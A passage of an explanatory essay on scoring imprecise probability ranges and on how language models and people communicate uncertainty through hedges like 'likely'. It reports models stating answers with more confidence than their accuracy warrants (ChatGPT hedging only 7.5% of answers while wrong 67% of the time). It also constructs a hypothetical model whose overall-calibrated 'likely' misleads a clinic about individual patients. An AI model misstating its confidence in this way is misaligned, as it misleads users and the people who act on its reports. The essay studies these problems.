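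The bigger problem is that a model can always pass by giving every claim the vacuous range 0 to 1, as Höltgen points out, because any number of true claims fits that range. The tester must therefore also judge how wide the ranges are. But simply preferring narrower ranges would favor points, because the narrowest range that passes is always a single point at the observed success rate.

### Charging for width

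The obvious compromise is to penalize both error and width. Seidenfeld and colleagues start with a lenient version of the Brier score, which uses the end of the range closer to the truth. The penalty for a range from p to q is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. The range 0 to 1 therefore always gets a penalty of zero, so they add a second penalty that grows with the width.

The table shows the penalties for ranges centered on 0.5, which are the same whether the claim is true or false:

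| Reported range | No charge for width | Width × 0.3 | Width × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 exactly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In the following three cases, the tester's penalty for width determines how wide a range people should report, whatever they believe. With no penalty, everyone should report 0 to 1. With the full penalty, which Seidenfeld and colleagues use as an example, everyone should report 0.5. With a penalty of 0.3, people whose honest ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.8 should both report 0.3 to 0.7.

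### Why no single penalty works

A cleverer formula would not solve the problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous score that gives one number can be strictly proper for ranges. The reason takes four steps:

1. Every range has two penalties, one for a true claim and one for a false claim.
2. Honesty is everyone's only best policy only if no range does at least as well as another in both cases. Otherwise, someone who believed the worse range could report the better one without risk.
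3. Two ranges can therefore never have the same penalty for a true claim, because one of them would do at least as well as the other for a false claim.
4. But the two ends of a range can vary independently, and a continuous penalty that depends on two numbers must take the same value for different pairs, just as a hillside has many places at the same height.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other. Single probabilities avoid the contradiction because only one number varies.

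Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, prove a slightly more general version as part of a debate about whether rational belief aims only at accuracy. They show that six assumptions are inconsistent. The first four are that beliefs can be ranges, that inaccuracy is a single number, that it depends only on the belief and the truth, and that similar ranges have similar inaccuracy (continuity). The fifth is that if a belief is rational, so is any alternative that is at least as accurate whatever the truth. The sixth is that rational people consider only their own belief rational. Giving up continuity would require a score that jumps almost everywhere, and allowing infinite penalties doesn't remove the inconsistency.

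They propose to drop the last assumption and require only that people find their own range as good as any other. But they prove that, under a few more conditions, every range then gets the same score as one exact probability inside it, so the scoring again treats a range as a point estimate. One of these conditions is that a range must score better than another if all its values are closer to the truth. For example, scoring each range by its midpoint gives the range from 0 to 1 the same score as 0.5.

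Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar conclusion using a mystery coin whose chance of heads is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.95. Schoenfield assumes an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that changes smoothly for single probabilities. Schoenfield also assumes that no range or single probability has a rival that is sometimes more accurate and never less accurate. If the coin lands heads, the accuracy of a single probability of heads goes from 0 to 1 as that probability rises from 0 to 1, so at some value it equals the accuracy of the range 0.05 to 0.95. That probability and the range must also be equally accurate if the coin lands tails, since otherwise one would be sometimes more accurate than the other and never less. The single probability is therefore as accurate as the range however the coin lands, so accuracy alone can't require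 anyone to adopt the range.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out that Schoenfield assumes more about rationality and less about the accuracy score than they do. The result is harder to dismiss because two different sets of assumptions lead to similar conclusions. But neither proof shows that ranges are useless. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think a range can record the quality of the evidence, which differs between a coin that someone has tossed dozens of times and one that nobody has examined. They don't think an accuracy score is the right way to measure that quality.

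Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove an even stronger result from the stricter requirement that an honest range do at least as well as any other report under every probability it contains. The range 0 to 1 includes certainty that the claim is true and certainty that it is false, so no other report can score higher than that range in either case. But someone who believes exactly 0.7 must also expect 0.7 to score at least as well as 0 to 1, which is possible only if the two reports get the same score in both cases. The same reasoning applies to other reports, so only a score that doesn't depend on the report meets the requirement.

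### Two scores in order

Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by using two numbers. They score the ends of the range separately and compare reports as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second score only when the first is tied:

- The lower-end score for a report of x is (1 − x)² if the claim is true and 1 + x² if it is false.
- The upper-end score for a report of y is 1 + (1 − y)² if the claim is true and y² if it is false.

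This works for a cautious forecaster, who judges each report by its highest expected penalty over the probabilities in the range. Suppose the doctor's honest range is 0.575 to 0.875. The extra 1 in the lower-end score ensures that her penalty is never smaller when the claim is false than when it is true, so her worst case is the lowest probability, 0.575. By the Brier derivation, her best report is then 0.575. Its worst expected penalty is 0.669, compared with 0.692 for reporting 0.725. The upper-end score adds the 1 when the claim is true instead, so her worst case is 0.875 and she should report 0.875.

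The method fails if the scores are added together, because the total has only one worst case, and an honest range may not minimize it. The doctor's worst-case total is 1.58 if she is honest, but 1.49 if she gives 0.575 for both ends. For someone with no idea, the total is always 2 for the honest range of 0 to 1, but always 1.5 for a report of exactly 0.5.

The method also depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. It still works if she first keeps only the reports that are best under at least one probability in her range, then chooses cautiously among them. But a doctor who uses the midpoint of her range to make decisions would report 0.725 for both ends.

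### Scores that depend on an attitude to error

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, replies that a score for ranges should favor some ranges over others, because people have two aims that compete. A wide range avoids error by leaving accurate probabilities open, whereas a narrow one does more to pin down the truth. Konek takes the penalties of the best and worst points in the range and combines them as

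α × (penalty of the best point) + (1 − α) × (penalty of the worst point).

A higher α gives more weight to avoiding error. With α at 0.5 or below, some other report does better than any given range wider than a single point, which leaves only single probabilities. With α at 0.7, someone who would otherwise report 0.5 should report 0.3 to 0.7. For ranges centered on 0.5, this version of the score gives the same penalties as the width charge of 0.3 in the table above.

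For scores built on the Brier score, a little calculus shows that a range survives only if the odds at its top are (α/(1 − α))² times the odds at its bottom. For 0.575 to 0.875, the odds are 1.35 and 7, a ratio of about 5.2, so α must be about 0.69. For 0.65 to 0.80, the range in which "likely" fully fits for the doctor, α must be about 0.59. Konek shows that every range survives for exactly one value of α above 0.5.

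On this account, two people with the same evidence can reasonably state different ranges because they weigh the two aims differently. Konek also shows that some range does better than any single probability if both the score and the way of choosing between reports are cautious enough, which answers the objection that accuracy can never favor ranges.

But with a fixed α, the range cannot narrow around 0.5 as evidence accumulates, so its width reflects α more than the evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should report 0.5, which requires an α of 0.5. To report 0.05 to 0.95 for the mystery coin, the same person would need an α of 0.95, though their priorities presumably don't change between coins.

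Konek suggests tailoring the score to each person, and notes that even the Brier score needs this. Suppose someone has £3, values each extra pound less than the last, and gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the penalties are in pounds, that person's best report is 0.136, 0.243 and 0.621. Tailoring works for an interviewer who can find out a person's attitudes separately. For a language model, the tester would have to learn α without relying on the ranges that α is supposed to explain. *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (Konek, 2023) extends the approach to beliefs described by the bets a person finds acceptable. It penalizes both wrongly judging a bet acceptable and failing to recognize a good one.

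### Scoring a range by the decision it leads to

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that evaluating a range requires knowing what the reader will do with it. In their method, a cautious reader chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the range, and the loss the reader then incurs is the range's score. They also assume that the cases come from several sources with different probabilities, such as different hospitals, and judge the forecast by the source where it does worst.

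Under this score, reporting the true set of probabilities is never worse than reporting any other fixed set. But it isn't always the only best report, since for every decision problem there is some true set for which a single probability scores just as well. The true set has an advantage when the forecaster doesn't know which decision the reader faces, because any forecast that really differs from it does worse in at least one decision problem. This is a good argument for ranges in a chatbot's answers, since one reader may use the same "likely" to decide whether to carry an umbrella and another to decide whether to have surgery.

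Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration separately, by analogy with insurance. In their analogy, the forecaster sells the reader insurance against the loss, at a price equal to the worst expected loss that the forecast implies. The forecast is calibrated if the insurer breaks even in the long run at the source where it does worst. For a single probability and a single source, the best forecast is also calibrated, but with several sources it may not be.

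In an invented example, a forecaster doesn't know which of two clinics a patient is from. At clinic A, half the patients have a fever, and pneumonia affects 50% of those with a fever and 10% of those without. Clinic B sees hardly anyone with a fever, and 15% of its patients without a fever have pneumonia. The reader loses dollars equal to the Brier penalty.

- If the forecast is 0.5 with a fever and 0.1 without, the average loss is $0.17 at clinic A and about $0.13 at clinic B. Any other forecast would do worse at clinic A, so this one has the best worst case. But it implies an insurance price of only $0.09 for a patient without a fever, so the insurer loses about $0.04 on each such patient at clinic B.
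- If the forecast without a fever is the range 0.10 to 0.15, a cautious reader acts on 0.15. The price rises to about $0.13, which covers clinic B. But the average loss at clinic A rises slightly, from $0.170 to $0.171.

The single number leads to better decisions in the worst case, but the range gives a more trustworthy account of the risk. A tester who scored only the decisions would therefore prefer the single number, even though it understates the risk at clinic B.

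Using ranges increased the loss more in an experiment with survey data from the 50 US states. Fröhlich and Williamson trained simple models to predict whether a person had a job. Their range forecast collected the predictions of 50 models, one per state. They tested it on four decision problems, which differed in the relative penalty for the two kinds of mistake. On new data, its loss in the worst state was 5% to 21% higher than that of the best single-number forecast. But it almost never understated the loss, whereas the single-number forecasts sometimes understated it by a lot.

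### A random way of using the range

Singh and colleagues also include the reader, but their reader announces in advance how the range will determine a decision. The forecaster receives a share of the reader's payoff. If the reader announces one fixed method, an honest report is optimal, but other reports can be equally good. For example, if the reader always acts on the midpoint, the forecaster would receive the same share for reporting 0.575 to 0.875 as for reporting exactly 0.725.

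Their solution is for the reader to announce only a probability distribution over methods. With the Brier score standing in for the reader's payoff, a simple version for one claim works like this:

1. The reader announces that a weight λ will be drawn at random from 0 to 1.
2. The forecaster reports a lower probability x and an upper probability y.
3. The reader draws λ, turns the range into the single number (1 − λ)x + λy, and scores that number against the outcome.

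Only the lower end counts when λ is 0, only the upper end counts when λ is 1, and both count in between. The forecaster combines the ends of her own range with the same λ, so she does best for every λ only if she reports both ends honestly. If the doctor's range is 0.575 to 0.875 and she reports 0.725 for both ends, her expected penalty is 0.0075 higher on average. Singh and colleagues prove that randomized scores of this type are strictly proper if the distribution covers every weighting and each exact probability leads to a different best action.

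This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the forecaster now has a rule for resolving her indecision. But she has to adopt that rule, so when λ is 1, she must evaluate her report as if the probability of pneumonia were 0.875. If she privately settled on 0.725 whatever the value of λ, she would do best to report 0.725 twice.

### What a training reward can teach

That condition matters for language models because developers often train them with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise its average reward. For single probabilities, a reward based on the Brier score is enough to encourage honest reports, as long as it also rewards correct answers. With the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Suppose the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If a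 model's true confidence is p and it reports p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This increases with p, so the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports its true confidence.

The same reward can train a model to use hedges if a lexicon assigns each hedge a number. If "possible" counts as 0.4, "likely" as 0.7 and "almost certain" as 0.95, the model does best by choosing the word whose number is nearest to its belief, so "likely" is the best choice for beliefs from 0.55 to 0.825. A reader who knew the lexicon could interpret "likely" as that range, even though the reward scores it as 0.7. The range would describe only how the model uses the word.

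The scores for ranges don't work as well in training. Suppose that a model's answers to a certain type of question are right 72% of the time. The table shows the report that would earn the best average reward under each method:

| Basis of the reward | Best report |
|---|---|
| Brier score for one number | 0.72 |
| Höltgen's count of true claims | Any range wide enough to pass, such as 0 to 1 |
| Generous Brier score plus width × 0.3 | 0.54 to 0.79 |
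| Konek's score with α = 0.7 | 0.52 to 0.86 |
| Seidenfeld and colleagues' two scores | 0.72 for both ends |
| Singh and colleagues' random weight | 0.72 for both ends |

The best reports don't depend on how firm the 72% is. The model might have good evidence on an irreducibly uncertain question, or it might be guessing from poor evidence. If its answers are right 72% of the time in both situations, every report has the same average reward in both. Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore train a model to state a range, but not to make the range wider when its evidence is poorer. Training on average reward reduces everything to one average, and the methods of Seidenfeld and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues produce honest ranges only from a forecaster who doesn't do that.

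A trainer could avoid this by making λ affect the outcomes. Suppose similar patients have pneumonia 57.5% of the time at one clinic and 87.5% at another. For each round, the trainer draws λ, takes a share λ of the cases from the second clinic and the rest from the first, and scores the model's range with the same λ. The model is given neither λ nor the clinic. The average penalty is then lowest when the model reports 0.575 to 0.875. This is only a sketch of a possible reward, since Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work. The trainer would also need to know which groups differ, and the range would describe only the difference between those groups, not other sources of uncertainty.

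The trainer could also compute the ranges first, for example from several adapters as Manchingal and colleagues do, and then train the model to repeat them. This needs no special score because the model would just be copying two numbers, but its ranges would be only as good as the computed ones.

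## Studies of readers, and what an honest vague report requires

A model with a sound range for its own belief still has to communicate that range to readers. If the range is 0.60 to 0.80 and the model writes "likely", readers will understand the range only if they take the word to mean roughly that. Organizations publish lexicons to standardize what such words mean, and psychologists have tested how much they help.

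### Numbers beside the words

US intelligence agencies use a lexicon from directive ICD 203, which defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very unlikely" as 5–20%. Readers normally have to look up these figures in a separate table. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from real intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the words. The others either could click a link to the table, could hover over the phrase to see its range, or saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

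The main score was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, the overlap with the official 5–20% is 10 points and the total span is 19, so the score is 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
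| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hover text helped little, partly because people ignored them. Only 47% of the link group opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Even among people who used the aids at least once, the overlap was only 44% for the link and 49% for the hover text. Publishing a chatbot's lexicon on a help page would therefore probably do little.

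The 66% is an average overlap, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of readers understood the phrases. The score also penalizes readers who are more exact than the lexicon. The doctor, for whom "likely" fully fits 0.65 to 0.80, would score 60% against the official 55–80%, although her range lies inside it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, prefer to measure the share of the reader's range that falls inside the official one, which would give her 100%. They report that agreement is higher in every group on this measure, but that brackets keep their advantage.

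A more serious limitation is that the brackets show the lexicon's range for a word, which is the same every time the word appears. They help readers understand the standard, but if a model doesn't follow that standard, or its uncertainty is much wider than the printed range, the brackets will make readers more certain of the wrong thing.

Mandel and Irwin also ran their own experiment, in which 1,202 people read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. The experiment used NATO's lexicon, where "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Some people saw the word, some the range and some both. The range worked as well alone as it did with the word, and either way it worked better than the word alone. Seeing the numbers changed where people placed their own ranges but didn't noticeably change the width of those ranges, which averaged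 32 points.

Among readers who saw only the word, the median best estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". About 11% of this group gave the same value, around 50%, as both their lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people can't easily translate such words into numbers. If so, none of the probability-based representations describes what "likely" means to them.

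### Speakers prefer words, listeners prefer numbers

Several studies that Mandel and Irwin cite found that people on average prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Words take less effort to produce, and experts often doubt that their audience can handle numbers. Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that speakers may also prefer words because a forecast in words is harder to check. Nobody in this work measured that motive, but the advantage to the speaker is real. If the events an adviser calls "likely" happen 60% of the time, the adviser can say that "likely" meant about 60%, a defense that writing "85%" would have ruled out.

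Not everyone prefers words to numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tended to prefer numbers, whereas Wintle and colleagues describe both professions as preferring words. Habit may explain part of the difference. A Canadian intelligence unit added figures to its forecasts for eight years, as in "very unlikely (1/10)", and its members resisted at first but got used to it.

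A language model has no reputation to protect in the way an adviser does, and its training seems to push it toward too much confidence rather than too much vagueness. Ulmer and colleagues describe earlier work in which reward models, which score answers during training, gave negative scores to statements with weakening phrases. They also cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time when asked to identify news articles but hedged only 7.5% of its answers. Readers cannot easily correct for this. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues showed in 2025 that people struggle to identify a model's wrong answers. A reader who accepts wrong answers as right will overestimate the model's accuracy.

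### Credibility after a miss

If numbers are easier to check, forecasters might expect to lose more credibility by using them. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this in two experiments with 258 and 601 people. Some participants read a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the later experiment). Others read "likely" or a figure of 70% or 75%. All participants imagined acting on the forecast, learned what the stock did, and rated the adviser's accuracy, credit or blame, and trustworthiness.

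After a low forecast, the adviser who had given a number kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely" if the stock rose, but less if it didn't. For high forecasts, the format made no difference, whatever the outcome. Earlier experiments by Jenkins and colleagues had covered only forecasts that missed, mostly low ones, so they seemed to show that giving a number protects a forecaster's credibility in general.

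Collins and Mandel explain the pattern by the direction a phrase points. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance of rising" mentions a possible gain and gives less clear advice. People then reward or punish the advice. This suggests that a well-calibrated adviser could gain credibility by using words for improbable events, since about four in five events given a 20% chance won't happen. But each participant judged only one forecast, so the experiments can't show what happens over a long series.

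Credibility is also a poor measure of calibration. Collins and Mandel found that a forecast's numerical error had almost no relation to the adviser's credibility once they accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it turned out well. On average, participants translated "unlikely" as 48% and "likely" as 63%. A developer who adjusted a model's hedges to preserve users' trust would mostly be changing the advice those hedges imply.

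### Whether models' hedges match their own uncertainty

Readers can't recover a model's belief from its hedges if the hedges don't follow that belief. *MetaFaith* tested whether they do for 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on ten sets of questions. It used a version of the faithfulness score that gives every level of confidence from 0 to 1 equal weight. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models averaged 0.36 to 0.54. Many answered decisively even when their repeated answers disagreed, which explains scores near 0.5. If a model never hedges and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between its wording and its confidence is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5.

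The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions. *MetaFaith* introduces prompts that instruct a model to reflect on its own confidence, which improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy did not reliably improve faithfulness, and two of them cut it from above 0.5 to below 0.3. A developer therefore can't assume that work on calibration will also make hedges faithful.

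These scores need a second measure alongside them, because a model could score higher by hedging everything equally. If each answer makes one claim and every claim sounds 50% certain, the average gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. A reader would learn nothing from such hedges, but they would score higher than any model did on any set of questions with the simple prompts.

The scores also depend on the language model that judges how decisive a sentence sounds. The judge in *MetaFaith* had a correlation of about 0.67 with human ratings of short hedged answers. Yona and colleagues' original scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21 on the same test.

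Even a faithful hedge describes confidence in one answer and leaves out the alternatives. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, evaluate sentences that summarize everything a model might have answered. For a question about France's main city, a good summary might give Paris 75% and mention Toulouse and Marseille as other possibilities. Their metric, SelfReflect, works like this:

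1. The tester collects 50 answers from the model.
2. The tester takes a further answer and hides one word.
3. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. The tester repeats this for many words and answers. The closer the two sets of predictions are, the better the summary.

SelfReflect scored a complete summary higher than one that left out some possibilities and details in 94% of cases, while a language model acting as judge did so in only 48%. Even advanced reasoning models did poorly at summarizing their own range of answers, but they could write good summaries if they first produced several answers to summarize. So a developer can get an honest description of the alternatives with extra computing, though it still doesn't show how firm each probability is.

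Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should express uncertainty more as people do, which includes using hedges consistently across conversations. They gave six models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or numbers but not both, or didn't express it at all. In the role of a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. Their calibration also varied a lot between roles. People hedge out of politeness too, but a listener who knows the speaker's position can allow for that. A chatbot's user usually can't see the instructions that assign its role.

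### What developers ask of hedges

In its published rules, Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or misleading implicature (what a sentence suggests without stating it). A deliberately vague answer violates Anthropic's honesty norms if it is meant to avoid controversy or placate someone.

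OpenAI (2025) has similar rules in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The assistant should be forthright about its confidence and clarify uncertainty whenever needed. OpenAI also counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, outlines the spec and lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline.

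These rules are sensible, but they don't settle how to report a vague belief. Suppose a model's belief about pneumonia runs from 0.60 to 0.85. A report of "72%" is more exact than that belief, though not clearly more or less confident.

### Four conditions, tested

The rules and the experiments suggest four conditions for an honest hedge:

- It fits the model's whole range of belief, as readers understand the word.
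- It is no vaguer than that belief and no more exact.
- The model uses it consistently.
- Someone can check it against outcomes.

If readers share the doctor's curve for "likely", the word fits a belief of 0.60 to 0.85 reasonably well. The fit is worst at the two ends of the range, where its degree is 0.67. The lowest degree is a better score than the average because the hedge should cover every value in the model's range. For a belief of 0.50 to 0.94, the lowest degree is 0, so "likely" fails even though it fits the midpoint perfectly. The model would have to use a longer phrase, such as "anywhere from an even chance to almost certain".

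Because people's membership curves differ, a tester should calculate this score separately for each reader. Suppose 70 of 100 readers have the doctor's curve, while the other 30 have one that rises in a straight line from degree 0 at a probability of 0.50 to degree 1 at 1.00. A probability of 0.60 fits "likely" to degree 0.67 for the 70 but only 0.20 for the 30. The average, 0.53, hides that the word would mislead those 30 readers. No single word can suit everyone, so this condition can only require a word that fits for most of the intended readers.

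**Precision.** The hedge must not be too vague, because fit alone would allow a model to call almost everything "possible". But it seems too strict to forbid all extra vagueness. A doctor who knows that the probability of pneumonia is exactly 72% is not being dishonest when she tells the patient it is "likely". Similarly, Ulmer and colleagues point out that people often say 50 when they mean 47, and that listeners take round numbers as approximate.

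A hedge's vagueness matters if the missing detail could change the reader's decision. If a patient would accept a treatment only above 70%, "likely" doesn't tell them whether the figure is high enough, and deliberately withholding that would be lying by OpenAI's definition. Being too exact is a different fault. A speaker who has no exact belief but presents 72% as one misdescribes what they believe. A better version of the condition is that a hedge should never be more exact than the belief, and should be vaguer only where the difference wouldn't matter to the reader.

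**Consistency.** A model should use a word for the same beliefs whenever readers would interpret it in the same way. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a model that always wrote "likely" for a probability of 20% would mislead everybody who didn't know its code. Words also shouldn't be tied to the same numbers in every subject, since readers take "chance" to mean a lower probability for a dangerous reaction to a flu shot than for a sprained ankle. So a model may change the probability it expresses with "likely" when there are four possible diagnoses instead of two, but not because of the user's status.

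A hedge can be checked if someone can say in advance which results would count against it. If "likely" has a published range of 55–80%, a success rate outside that range would count against it. Without a published range, a tester can still use readers' curves if they choose the curves before seeing the results. No single ordinary score rewards honest ranges, so the tester has to examine the fit, the width and the success rate separately.

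An honest hedge must be checkable, but it doesn't have to pass the check. If a model is sincerely confident in claims that often turn out false, "almost certainly" is still an honest report of its belief, and the failed check shows a fault in its knowledge.

### A calibrated word that misleads

A hedge can also pass a check against outcomes and still be dishonest. Suppose a model writes "likely pneumonia" for 200 patients:

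| Patients | Model's belief | Patients with pneumonia | Fit of "likely" to the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with clear signs on an X-ray | 0.95 | 95 | 0 |
| 100 with only a cough and a fever | 0.50 | 50 | 0 |

Of the 200 patients, 145 (72.5%) have pneumonia. This is the midpoint of the doctor's "likely", so the calibration error under the point reading is zero. The overall success rate also fits the word to degree 1, but the word doesn't fit the model's belief about any individual patient.

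The harm depends on what readers do. Suppose a clinic treats patients at once if the probability of pneumonia is at least 0.55, and otherwise orders a scan first. Its staff take "likely" to mean 0.575 to 0.875, so they treat all 200 patients. If the model had written "about an even chance" for the 100 patients with only a cough and a fever, the clinic would have scanned them first and found that 50 did not need treatment.

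The standard faithfulness measure would give little sign of the problem. Reading "likely" as 0.725 puts it 0.225 away from both beliefs, so the simple faithfulness score is 0.775. To catch the problem, a tester would have to compare the word with the model's belief for each patient, or think to separate the patients with X-rays from the others.

### A number that is too exact

Suppose a different model has a patient's notes but not the X-ray. The probability of pneumonia would be 0.60 if the X-ray were clear and 0.85 if it showed a shadow on the lung, but the model has no basis for judging which result is more probable. This time, the clinic treats at 0.70 or above.

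If the model outputs "72%", the clinic treats the patient at once. If it outputs "likely", staff who share the doctor's curve know that the word covers values on both sides of 0.70. A careful reader would then look for more information, and the X-ray would settle the decision. The word is more honest because it fits every value the model treats as plausible, while "72%" is an arbitrary choice among them.

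Someone who thinks that a rational person may adopt any number in the range could object that 72% is honest if the model would act on it. That is a fair defense of "my best guess is 72%, but I haven't seen the X-ray", but a weaker one of "72%" alone, because the reader would naturally assume that the figure came from something like a record of similar patients. "Likely" isn't a full report either, since a doctor who knew the exact probability could use the same word. "Likely, between 60% and 85% depending on the X-ray" is better than either. The example therefore counts only against unexplained exact numbers.

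### Should a model always add a number?

The best argument for always adding a number is that readers understand words alone poorly. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, putting numbers in brackets beside the words roughly doubled the overlap between readers' interpretations and the lexicon, far more than any less direct method did. Readers also prefer numbers, and a number makes it harder for a developer to explain away a poor record. The Canadian intelligence unit reported that its figures drew more attention to the analysts' judgments and made their uncertainty more transparent.

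However, a number can imply knowledge that the model doesn't have. Ulmer and colleagues warn that users may give a model's figures too much authority, and suggest that imprecise words may be useful because they signal that the uncertainty is itself imprecise. They found calibration errors of up to 44% in models' own expressions of uncertainty. A range avoids the false exactness of a point only if it is wide enough, and models tend to state ranges that are too narrow, at least for quantities. Numbers also help some readers less than others. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people with weaker numerical skills agreed less with the lexicon even when they had access to its figures.

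The word is still useful beside the number because it can make the implied advice clearer. "A 20% chance that the treatment works" might encourage a patient who would be put off by "unlikely to work". Collins and Mandel recommend giving the forecast as a number and the advice as an explicit argument. A model could do this more easily than most human experts, since it can explain its reasons with little effort.

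Requiring a number for every claim would make long answers hard to read and produce many numbers that have no basis. A number is most valuable when a decision could depend on it and the developer has tested the model's figures on similar questions. In those cases, the model should give its own range next to the word, not the lexicon's, and state what would narrow it. If the decision matters but nobody has tested the figures, saying so is more honest than giving a percentage. The word "possibly" is enough for a politician's birth year mentioned in passing.
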